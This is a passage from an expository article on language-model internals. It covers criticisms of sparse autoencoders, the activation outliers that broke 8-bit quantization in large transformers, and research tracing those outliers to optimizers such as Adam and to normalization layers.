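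The superposition hypothesis came from a different problem. Elhage and colleagues say that polysemantic neurons led to it. They cite *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article on image models, for the neurons and *Zoom In*, a 2020 article, for the hypothesis. Both appeared before the paper on CLIP's neurons, so CLIP's neurons can't have prompted the hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues trace the modern notion of superposition to earlier work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh, who later led the CLIP research. They trace dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, to Olshausen and Field's 1990s work on natural images and the brain.

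The early finds did have some influence. Tigges and colleagues note that a sentiment neuron implies a linear representation of sentiment, because a single unit is one possible direction. Elhage and colleagues say they originally turned to toy models to understand the cleanly interpretable neurons in larger models. Chris Olah worked on both the early finds and the later research, co-writing the paper on CLIP's multimodal neurons, *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

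The dates suggest that researchers would probably have made this change without either discovery, though citations are an imperfect record of what inspired anyone. Units like the sentiment neuron were evidence that a network could represent a high-level concept in a simple way, which gave researchers a reason to keep looking. But they had to change their method because most other units made no sense.

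### The case against sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder always produces features, and its loss doesn't measure whether they are the ones the model uses. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied two problems with these features, splitting and absorption. In splitting, a general feature such as maths breaks up into narrower ones, such as algebra and geometry, in a larger autoencoder. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of its own examples because a more specific feature activates in its place.

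The penalty encourages absorption. Suppose a text about algebra activates a maths feature and an algebra feature, with directions of length 1 at right angles. The penalty is 2*λ*. If the algebra feature's direction also includes the maths direction, one feature of length √2 can represent both, and the penalty falls to 1.41*λ*. The autoencoder then leaves the maths feature off, so a researcher who uses that feature to find maths will miss the algebra.

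The controls with random weights and random dictionaries raised doubts about interpretability scores. Other researchers asked whether the features help with practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists some encouraging earlier results, such as removing bias from classifiers, but notes that each study examined a single example and that the comparisons varied in rigour. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on autoencoder features and compared them with ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the model's internal state. The autoencoder probes did worse on average in every setting they tried. Adding them to a collection of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement.

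*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the team wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform other methods. Early results often looked promising, but the advantage disappeared once the team found a strong enough method to compare against.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion when they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, and the team made basic research on them a lower priority. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had named scaling up autoencoders as one of their two main goals. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the two negative results are not fully independent. But both men had helped develop gated autoencoders, so they were not hostile to the method.

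The best reply is that these tests use autoencoders for a job that suits probes. Training a probe requires knowing what to look for and having labelled examples of it. Training an autoencoder requires neither, and it can find features that nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues also compared their features with directions they had calculated from the same handful of examples. They couldn't interpret any of those directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. This is a real advantage, but they tested only a few cases and said they didn't yet know whether it would matter in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

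Even a perfect dictionary would leave much of the model unexplained, because it would not show how features affect one another. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that superposition also makes these effects harder to study, because features that share dimensions can appear to have connections that are only a by-product of the sharing. They call this a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour in general, not just on one example.

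These criticisms weaken the case for learned dictionaries more than the case for directions, because a linear probe also uses a direction, and Smith and colleagues found that probes took little compute and worked very well. If you can name a concept and label examples of it, a probe is now the sensible place to start. Researchers still use autoencoders to explore, as in the 2026 search for the attention heads that read text in CLIP, but they have good reason to compare the results with a random dictionary and a simple probe before trusting a feature's name.

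## Why did 8-bit compression break large language models?

While interpretability researchers were moving away from single units, engineers who wanted to run language models on cheaper hardware had to deal with a few single coordinates of the residual stream. In trained models, these coordinates hold values many times larger than the rest, across many layers and tokens, although no coordinate is special in the simplified account of the transformer given earlier. Researchers call them outlier features, and they are best known for ruining 8-bit compression.

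### How one large value spoils the rest

Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with 175 billion weights takes up 350 gigabytes. Quantization to 8-bit integers halves that to 175 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight 24-gigabyte consumer graphics cards. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) aimed to quantize models this way without making their predictions worse.

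The most common method is absolute-maximum, or absmax, quantization. You take a list of values *x*, find the largest absolute value *m*, and convert each value to an integer from −127 to 127:

*q* = round(127*x* / *m*)

Multiplying *q* by *m*/127 gives back an approximation of *x*. The possible results are evenly spaced, with a step of *m*/127 between neighbours, so the largest value in the list sets the precision of all the others.

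Tim Dettmers, who led the work, gives an example on his blog. He takes ten values like those in a large model's internal state, nine of them small and one −67, and rounds them with and without the −67.

| Original value | Rounded without the −67 | Rounded with the −67 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| −0.23 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
| −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
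| −0.29 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| −2.11 | −2.11 | −2.11 |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| −67.00 | (left out) | −67.00 |

Without the −67, the largest absolute value is 2.11 and the step is 0.017, so two values are off by 0.01 and the rest are correct to two decimal places. With the −67, the step is 67/127 = 0.53, so three values round to zero and five round to 0.53 or −0.53. The average error rises from about 0.003 to 0.12, and such errors add up from layer to layer.

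An obvious remedy is to give each coordinate its own step, but that would slow the arithmetic down. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the token's values. If *xⱼ* ≈ *sXⱼ* and *wⱼ* ≈ *tWⱼ*, where *Xⱼ* and *Wⱼ* are integers, then

Σ*ⱼ* *xⱼwⱼ* ≈ *st* Σ*ⱼ* *XⱼWⱼ*

The chip can do the whole sum in fast integer arithmetic and multiply by *st* once at the end. This still works if every token has its own *s* and every output has its own *t*, an arrangement Dettmers and colleagues call vector-wise quantization. It stops working if *s* differs between coordinates, because the chip would then have to rescale each term before adding it. A separate *s* for each token is little help when nearly every token has a huge value in the same coordinate.

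### Where the method failed

Earlier work on 8-bit transformers had covered only models with fewer than 350 million weights. Dettmers and colleagues studied models with up to 175 billion. They wrote that they wanted to find out at what scale quantization fails, and why.

One set of tests measured the accuracy of OPT, a family of models from Meta, on four language tasks. Models compressed with the most precise earlier 8-bit method were about as accurate as the 16-bit models up to about 6.7 billion weights. Beyond that size, their accuracy dropped sharply, and for the largest models it fell to the level of guessing.

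They also measured perplexity in a second family of models. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, and a value of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Method | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression (32-bit) | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
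| Absmax, one step for all tokens | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Absmax, vector-wise | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| Zeropoint, one step for all tokens | 56.66 | 16.24 | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

Without compression, each larger model predicted better than the one before. With either kind of absmax quantization, the largest model did worse than the one half its size. But compression also hurt the smallest model. Vector-wise quantization raised its perplexity by 40%, compared with about 6% at 6.7 billion weights and 32% at 13 billion. On this measure, the serious failure appeared at a larger model size than in the accuracy tests.

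Zeropoint quantization worked up to a larger model size than absmax because its range isn't centred on zero. In the example above, absmax reserves half of its levels for positive numbers up to 67, although the row contains none larger than 0.34. Zeropoint quantization spreads its levels from −67 to 0.34, which cuts the step to 0.27. This helps with most outlier features, whose values are either all positive or all negative. In models with 13 billion weights, however, the values had grown so large that even a step half as large was too coarse.

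### 150,000 outliers in six coordinates

To study the large values, Dettmers and colleagues needed a definition that would exclude occasional spikes. They counted a coordinate as an outlier feature if it met three conditions:

- its value reached at least 6 in absolute terms;
- it did so in at least 25% of the model's layers;
- it did so for at least 6% of the token positions.

They chose a magnitude cutoff of 6 because compression stopped doing damage once they handled everything above it separately. Ordinary coordinates usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5. They set the other two cutoffs so that the definition picked out a single coordinate in their smallest model. Both choices are reasonable, but the exact counts depend on them.

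| Model | Outlier coordinates | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median value of the most common outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million weights | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| Meta, 1.3 billion | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| Meta, 2.7 billion | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| Meta, 6.7 billion | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| Meta, 13 billion | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

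In the model with 6.7 billion weights, a 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six of roughly 4,000 coordinates. To check whether a software bug was responsible, the researchers tested models that three organisations had trained with different software, ran them in two different programs, and found the outliers every time.

The table's apparent jump between 6 and 6.7 billion weights is between models from different developers. The researchers also found that the change looks gradual when plotted against perplexity, so size alone may not explain it.

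They then tested whether the models use these coordinates by setting them to zero. The largest weight an attention head gives to any one token fell from about 40% to about 20% on average, and perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%. Setting seven random coordinates to zero did much less damage, lowering the largest attention weight by at most 0.3% and raising perplexity by 0.1%. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because zero is close to the usual value of an ordinary coordinate and very far from −40. Part of the damage may therefore come from giving later layers a value they never received in training.

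### Treating a few coordinates separately

Because the outliers occupy so few coordinates, Dettmers and colleagues could afford to leave those coordinates uncompressed. Their method splits each multiplication in two. Any coordinate with a value of at least 6 goes into a set *O*, and the chip multiplies those coordinates in 16 bits and all the others in 8 bits:

output ≈ Σ*ⱼ* in *O* *xⱼwⱼ* + *st* Σ*ⱼ* not in *O* *XⱼWⱼ*

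This takes the −67 out of the row of ten values and brings the step back down to 0.017. More than 99.9% of the values still go through the 8-bit multiplication. Combined with vector-wise steps, the method restored the 13-billion-weight model's perplexity to 12.45, the same as without compression. It also shrank the 176-billion-weight model BLOOM by a factor of 1.96.

The method saves memory more reliably than it saves time. In tests on a single layer's multiplication, it ran 1.81 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic at the size used in a 175-billion-weight model, but only 0.86 times as fast at the size used in a 6.7-billion-weight one. Generating a token with BLOOM took 253 milliseconds on eight GPUs, compared with 239 before compression, but the compressed model could also run on three GPUs at about the same speed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had been looking for ways to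 run BLOOM on fewer GPUs when it heard about the research, and it later built the method into its software library.

### Two pitches for one paper

Dettmers writes on his blog that he tried two pitches for the paper at NAACL, a conference on language processing. One was about compressing large models without making them worse, and the other was about outliers that change what transformers learn and how they work. He came away thinking that quantization research is "like printers", because nobody cares about printers but everybody is happy when they work. He devoted most of the post to the outliers.

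The anecdote describes how Dettmers presented the result, but not how he found it. The paper presents the outliers as the explanation for a failure that the researchers had deliberately provoked. By that account, they noticed an anomaly and then planned a search for its cause. Neither the paper nor the post says when Dettmers first noticed the outliers or whether he had read about them elsewhere.

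The post also contains ideas that he left out of the paper because he couldn't verify them well enough, and he asks readers to treat them with caution. The main one is that transformers do two kinds of processing, one that represents the input and one that removes features that don't matter. A single large coordinate could do the removing. Suppose its value is always near −60. If a unit in the next layer gives it a weight of 1, the coordinate adds −60 to the unit's total, and the cutoff at zero turns the unit off whatever else the input contains. If the weight is −1, the coordinate adds 60 and the unit stays on. Any layer can use the coordinate this way as long as it has the same sign for nearly every token. However, the post describes no experiment that shows a trained model doing this.

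Dettmers also reports that once the outliers reach every layer, attention concentrates on very few tokens and researchers can delete less than 5% of the feedforward weights without serious harm, down from about 30%. He concludes that there are two types of transformer and that findings about one shouldn't be generalized to the other. This would matter a great deal to interpretability researchers, who often study small models. But the evidence is limited, because the paper's survey of outliers included only two models with 6.7 billion weights or more, both from the same family.

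### Four earlier sightings

Dettmers and colleagues acknowledged that others had described outlier features before them. Four groups had come across these features in much smaller models, each while working on something else.

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, examined the vectors that BERT and its relative RoBERTa produce for words. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 held the largest value in every vector they looked at. In BERT, coordinate 557 held the smallest value in 96.6% of them. The same coordinates stood out in the models' positional embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the text. When the researchers trained a RoBERTa model without positional embeddings, it had no such outliers. But that model couldn't use word order, and its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for a normal one, so the outliers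 may have been missing because the model had learned so little.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, approached the subject from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a model smaller. Other researchers had found that transformers tolerate a great deal of it. Kovaleva and colleagues looked at LayerNorm, the rescaling step that the simplified account of the residual stream leaves out. It subtracts the average *μ* of a vector's values, divides by their standard deviation *σ*, and then adjusts each coordinate with two learned weights, *γ* and *β*:

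*yⱼ* = *γⱼ*(*xⱼ* − *μ*)/*σ* + *βⱼ*

Setting *γⱼ* and *βⱼ* to zero removes coordinate *j* from the layer's output. The team found two coordinates with unusually large weights in most of the 12 layers of the standard version of BERT. Removing both from every layer changed only 48 of the model's roughly 110 million weights, but the loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Removing random pairs of coordinates raised it to 2.31 on average. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85, and the model garbled even words that the researchers hadn't hidden from it.

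In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed that outliers distort a common measure of how similar two words are. Researchers often compare words by the cosine similarity of their vectors, and by this measure any two words in the last layer of GPT-2 look almost identical. One large coordinate can cause this. The vectors (60, 1, 0) and (60, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9997, but if you drop the first coordinate, it is 0. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every coordinate to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Similarities then agreed better with human judgements in almost every layer, and the late layers did about as well as the middle ones. The outliers had hidden information about word meaning that earlier studies thought was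 largely lost in the late layers.

The closest forerunner of *LLM.int8()* was *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2021), from the chipmaker Qualcomm. It showed that compressing BERT to 8 bits lowered its average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 83.06 to 71.03. Compressing only the weights gave 83.23, so the loss came from compressing the activations. The researchers then left one kind of activation uncompressed at a time. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 43% with every activation in 8 bits and 83% when they left the sum of each feedforward layer's input and output uncompressed. They traced the problem to very large values in a few coordinates of the layer's output.

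This BERT model has about a sixtieth as many weights as the models whose accuracy Dettmers and colleagues saw collapse, so compression could break small models too, at least with one step for all tokens. The smallest model's score of 87.76 in the perplexity table is consistent with that. Bondarenko and colleagues also found similar remedies. Keeping 22% of the activation tables in 16 bits restored the GLUE score to 82.43, and sorting the coordinates by range into six groups, each with its own step, restored it to 82.45. Dettmers and colleagues refined the first remedy by keeping individual coordinates in 16 bits instead of whole tables.

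### Do the outliers matter to the model?

The earlier papers seem to disagree about whether models need the outliers. Kovaleva and colleagues saw models collapse without them. When Luo and colleagues set them to zero and trained classifiers on the resulting vectors, accuracy changed by half a point at most. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no influence on the models' predictions.

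The likely explanation is that the researchers intervened in different places. Luo and colleagues changed the vectors after the model had finished computing them. Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate at a time from one of the last four layers. Kovaleva and colleagues removed outliers from every layer at once. Their own results fit this explanation. Removing the outliers only from BERT's last layer did little harm, and the harm grew as they included more earlier layers. When they fine-tuned the model after removing the outliers, it recovered almost completely. The outliers therefore seem to matter while the model is processing text, but you can discard them from its final vectors.

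### Who knew of whom

Luo and colleagues first posted their paper in November 2020, and Kovaleva and colleagues posted theirs in May 2021. Each group later added a note calling the other's work contemporaneous, and Kovaleva and colleagues described the two studies as independent. Timkey and van Schijndel cite both. The Qualcomm paper, which appeared in the same month as Timkey and van Schijndel's, doesn't mention the other three in its main text. Dettmers and colleagues cite all four and say their own work adds the connection with scale and the effect on compression.

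None of these groups seems to have been looking for outlier coordinates, but four teams found them in less than a year, so the discovery can't have taken much luck. The values are so large that anyone who plots a model's internal state is likely to notice them. The outliers recur across models, but their location is arbitrary. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two published copies of the same BERT design had outliers in different coordinates and with opposite signs. The sentiment unit also recurred across training runs, but its sign changed.

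### What engineers do about outliers now

*LLM.int8()* keeps the outliers out of the 8-bit arithmetic, which requires a second multiplication for every layer. *SmoothQuant* (2022) avoids this by making the outliers smaller. It divides an outlier coordinate by a fixed factor and multiplies the corresponding weights by the same factor, so the product doesn't change. For example, a value of −67 times a weight of 0.02 is −1.34. Dividing the value by 16 and multiplying the weight by 16 gives −4.19 × 0.32, which is also −1.34. The largest value in the row is now 4.19, so the step falls from 0.53 to 0.033.

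The weights become harder to round, but Qualcomm's test on BERT suggests they can lose some precision without harm. SmoothQuant reports 8-bit compression without loss of accuracy for models with up to 530 billion weights. All the large matrix multiplications run in 8 bits, which halves memory use and makes the models up to 1.56 times as fast.

Another option is to leave the activations unrounded. Dettmers and colleagues mention GLM-130B, a model whose developers stored the weights in 8 bits but did the arithmetic in 16. This saves memory without treating outliers specially, but it gives up the speed of integer arithmetic. Other engineers divide the values into smaller groups, each with its own rounding step, so that an outlier makes the rounding coarser only in its own group.

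An 8-bit floating-point format (FP8) also helps, because its steps grow with the size of the value. In one common version, the steps are 0.0625 between 0.25 and 0.5, and 16 between 64 and 128. The −67 would be rounded to −64, but it would no longer wipe out the small values next to it. Dettmers and colleagues expected this format to work better than integers, but the GPUs of the time didn't support it. Newer GPUs do, and *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) lists FP8 training among the responses to outliers.

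All of these methods cope with outliers a model already has, but some researchers would rather train models without them. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), a later paper by Bondarenko's group, links the outliers to attention heads that learn to leave the residual stream unchanged. It proposes two changes to the attention layer that make the trained model much easier to compress.

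## What causes activation outliers?

Researchers have attributed outliers to the size of models, the settings used in training, the uneven frequency of words, the layers that rescale the residual stream, and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Some of these explanations compete, but others answer different questions, such as why a model has very large internal values at all, or why those values fall on single coordinates when the model could spread the same information over hundreds.

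### Size or predictive skill?

*LLM.int8()* made outliers well known for spreading through a model at about 6.7 billion weights. On his blog, Dettmers describes how they build up in smaller models. Up to 1.3 billion weights, the affected coordinates can differ between layers and between batches of text. As models get larger, more layers share the same coordinate, and at 6.7 billion weights all of them do. Beyond that size the outlier values grow quickly, reaching about 95 at 66 billion weights.

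Dettmers calls only this last stage a phase shift. The growth before it is gradual and, the paper found, follows perplexity more closely than size. Larger models usually have lower perplexity, but a model trained on more text can predict better than another of the same size. Kovaleva and colleagues found that outliers emerge early in training, and *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) reports the same. Perplexity falls during training while the number of weights stays fixed, so size can't be the whole explanation. Perplexity doesn't identify what produces the outliers either, because it only measures the result of training.

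### The settings of a training run

OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B are almost the same size, yet simple 8-bit compression badly damages OPT and does BLOOM little harm. The two models differ in too many ways to show why. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, therefore trained models with 6 billion weights from scratch, changing one or two settings at a time. They varied four settings:

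- weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step;
- gradient clipping, which limits the size of unusually large gradients;
- dropout;
- the 16-bit number format used in training. The bf16 format covers a much wider range than fp16, in which very small numbers are more likely to become zero.

They compressed each model's weights and activations to 8 bits after 75,000 training steps and measured the average change in performance on eight language tasks.

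| Setting | Values tried | Change after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, without gradient clipping | 0.1 / 0.01 / 0.001 | −0.09% / −0.26% / −1.36% |
| Gradient clipping, with weight decay of 0.001 | on / off | +0.41% / −1.36% |
| Dropout | 0 / 0.1 / 0.4 / 0.8 | +0.32% / +0.31% / −0.27% / −0.57% |
| Number format, with weight decay of 0.1 | bf16 / fp16 | +0.32% / −0.76% |
| Number format, with weight decay of 0.01 | bf16 / fp16 | +0.77% / −1.73% |

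In slides on the work, Ahmadian and colleagues call the number format the most significant of the four factors. This fits the comparison of BLOOM and OPT that prompted the study, because BLOOM's developers used bf16 and OPT's used fp16.

The differences are small, though. Rounding discards information and shouldn't improve a model, so the gains of up to 0.77% suggest roughly how much the scores vary by chance. Only the two or three largest losses clearly exceed that variation. The dropout result is particularly doubtful, because He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* that removing dropout from a model with 125 million weights raised their measure of outliers from 25.6 to 46.7.

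Ahmadian and colleagues then used the best settings (bf16, weight decay of 0.1, gradient clipping and no dropout) to train models with up to 52 billion weights. In the three figures they give for the largest model, compression lowered performance by 0.24% and 0.26% and raised it by 0.08%. These changes are negligible next to the 42% drop that Dettmers and colleagues had reported for OPT-66B. A large model can therefore avoid the failure, but the experiment doesn't show which setting was responsible, because the team never trained a 52-billion-weight model with the worse settings. At 6 billion weights, compression lowered performance by less than 2% even with the worst settings.

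The study is better evidence about what makes compression fail than about what makes outliers form. The outlier definition from *LLM.int8()* uses a cutoff of 6, which was too high to give usable counts for comparing the 6-billion-weight models. Lower cutoffs gave counts that didn't clearly match the compression damage.

### Common words

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the values in BERT's and RoBERTa's outlier coordinates correlated with how often each token appears in the training data, much more strongly than the values in random coordinates did. When they removed the outliers, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often.

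One experiment tested whether token frequency causes outliers by training three smaller BERT models from the same random starting weights. Their training text differed in the number of separators, special tokens that mark where a sentence or passage ends and are among the most common tokens in the data. For the third model, many common tokens were also replaced with random rare ones. The table shows each model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

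| Training text | Full model | Without its most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, many common tokens replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The last row supports the hypothesis, since flattening the frequencies left no outlier that the model depended on heavily. But the altered text also produced a worse model, which the researchers acknowledge may account for part of the effect. The middle row is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it had about a tenth as many separators, yet removing its outlier did more damage. They suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one.

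Outliers also appeared in an image transformer, which has no vocabulary, but not in models trained on proteins and audio, whose vocabularies have only 30 to 40 tokens. Token frequency may well explain which tokens carry the largest values, but it doesn't explain why those values fall on single coordinates.

### Why single coordinates are a puzzle

In the simplified account of the transformer, you can rotate the residual stream without changing the output, because every layer reads from it through a matrix that you can adjust to match. If *x* is a token's vector and *W* is the matrix, the layer receives *Wx*. Now rotate the vector with a rotation matrix *R*, and change the layer's matrix to *WR*ᵀ. Because *R*ᵀ*R* leaves every vector unchanged, the layer receives

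(*WR*ᵀ)(*Rx*) = *Wx*

A similar adjustment works for the matrices that write to the residual stream. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a trained model in this way before compressing it, which removes the outliers without changing the output.

A model might have a good reason to keep one very large value along some direction, but that wouldn't explain why the direction is a coordinate axis, since only a few of the infinitely many directions are. In a stream with 1,000 coordinates, a value of 60 along a random direction would contribute about 60/√1000 = 1.9 to each coordinate, too little for anyone to notice an outlier. Something in the model or its training must therefore favour the axes.

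Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated what causes activation outliers in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They measured the outliers using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the values' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and so do the coordinates of a vector made up of random directions. If 999 coordinates are 1 or −1 and one is 60, the kurtosis is about 610. Some later papers subtract 3 and call the result excess kurtosis, so a bell curve scores 0.

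Their model had 200 million weights and 1,280 coordinates. Its kurtosis was far above 3, but fell almost exactly to 3 when they rotated the vectors at random. They then tested possible causes:

1. LayerNorm's separate weights for each coordinate do depend on the axes. They replaced it with a version that multiplies all coordinates by a single learned number and doesn't subtract the mean. Kurtosis stayed high or even rose a little.
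2. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one can lose the small one. A model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when the team rotated the trained model, its loss of about 3.02 barely changed.
3. They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It predicted as well as before. The stream's kurtosis was now close to 3, but the same vectors had outliers again once rotated into the coordinates that the layers used.
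4. They trained another model with a different rotation for every layer. It also predicted as well as before, and its outliers almost disappeared.

Outliers therefore appear in the coordinates in which the layers compute, and only when many layers share those coordinates. At least at this size, the model can predict accurately without them. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the optimizer. Elhage and colleagues stressed that they had reached this explanation by elimination and couldn't rule out a cause they hadn't thought of. They didn't train a model without Adam.

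### Why Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent changes the weights by −*ηg*, where *g* is the gradient and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (*m*) and squared gradient (*v*), and changes that weight by

−*η* *m* / (√*v* + *ε*)

where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Weights with consistently small gradients therefore get much larger steps than they would under gradient descent. On the very first step, *m* equals the gradient and √*v* equals its absolute value, so every weight moves by almost exactly *η*, up or down.

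Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient is (3, 1) and *η* is 0.1. If you turn the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient at the same position becomes (2.83, −1.41). The last column below converts the second step back to the original axes.

| Optimizer | Step in original axes | Step in turned axes | Turned step, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (−0.30, −0.10) | (−0.28, 0.14) | (−0.30, −0.10) |
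| Adam | (−0.10, −0.10) | (−0.10, 0.10) | (−0.14, 0) |

Gradient descent moves the network to the same place whichever axes you use, but Adam's steps for the two choices of axes point 45 degrees apart, so the choice affects what the network learns.

In the forum post *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested whether Adam causes the outliers. They trained a model with 12 million weights on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which treats all axes alike. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 without it. They call this result conclusive, but it comes from one very small model. Gradient descent also needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the two runs differed in more than their treatment of the axes.

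He and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on models with about 130 million weights. An optimizer called SOAP uses the same scaling rule as AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but first rotates the weights into axes computed from the gradients. SOAP produced far smaller outliers than AdamW. Rotating the axes had the same effect with AdaFactor, another optimizer that scales each weight separately. Lowering the learning rate also reduced outliers, as did raising *ε*, which makes the scaling less extreme.

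None of this explains why Adam concentrates large values on a few axes instead of treating them as special in some harmless way. Caples and Neuhaus list the exact mechanism as an open question.

### When replacing Adam is not enough

Muon is a newer optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole. It factors the averaged gradient as *G* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* are rotations (or reflections) and Σ contains only scaling factors, and uses *UV*ᵀ as the step. If you rotate the axes, the gradient becomes *U*Σ*V*ᵀ*R* and the step becomes *UV*ᵀ*R*, which is the old step rotated. Muon therefore treats all axes alike. If Adam were the only cause of outliers, switching to Muon should eliminate them.

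In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 1.4 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and two changes to the model | 0.04 |

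The researchers trained the embeddings, which are the tokens' starting vectors, with Adam because Muon was slow for them. Their first change replaced the separate normalization weights for each coordinate with a single weight. The second added a learned matrix that mixes the coordinates of the embeddings, so that a large value in one would spread across the others. Excess kurtosis was 67 with only the first change and 703 with only the second.

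Outliers apparently return if even a few parts of the model still depend on the axes, and Park and colleagues suggest that outliers spread through the model once they form anywhere. This would also explain why Elhage and colleagues saw no benefit from the single normalization weight, since they kept Adam. This explanation fits the tiny model less well, because replacing Adam was enough there. The difference could come from the model's size or the optimizer that replaced Adam.

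With both changes, the team trained a model on a trillion tokens without outliers appearing. Training took only about 2% longer than with Adam.

### How normalization contributes

Large LayerNorm weights, like those Kovaleva and colleagues found in BERT, can amplify outliers, but a model can develop outliers without them. Ahmadian and colleagues noticed that every LayerNorm scaling weight equals 1 in an OPT model of about 6 billion weights. When He and colleagues compared versions of a model, the one whose normalization had no learned weights had the largest outliers.

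They then removed the standard normalization layers. To keep training stable, they reduced each layer's contribution to the residual stream and added a step to stop attention from concentrating too heavily on single tokens. The table shows the results for models with 125 million weights. Their version of kurtosis first averages each coordinate's size over many tokens. It is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and equals the number of coordinates if all but one are zero.

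| Normalization layers | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Removed | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Removed | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Either change prevents most of the damage, and both together prevent nearly all of it. The researchers conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization and an optimizer that scales each weight separately. This is the best-supported explanation, because they changed each factor while holding the other constant, and neither change made the uncompressed model worse.

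They also offer a partial explanation of the interaction. Take *n* tokens whose vectors have *d* coordinates, scaled so that the average squared value is 1. For every pair of tokens, including each token with itself, compute the dot product and square it. The total always satisfies

total = *n*²*d* × kurtosis + correlations between coordinates

The total depends only on how similar the tokens are, so rotation doesn't change it. But rotation can move part of the total from one term on the right to the other, as the smallest possible example shows.

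| Vectors of two tokens | Total | Kurtosis term | Correlation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| (1.41, 0) and (1.41, 0) | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The kurtosis term is 8 when both coordinates are equally large, so only the second row has an outlier. An outlier requires similar tokens, which raise the total, and their shared direction must lie along an axis. The third row has no outlier because it has the same tokens rotated away from the axis.

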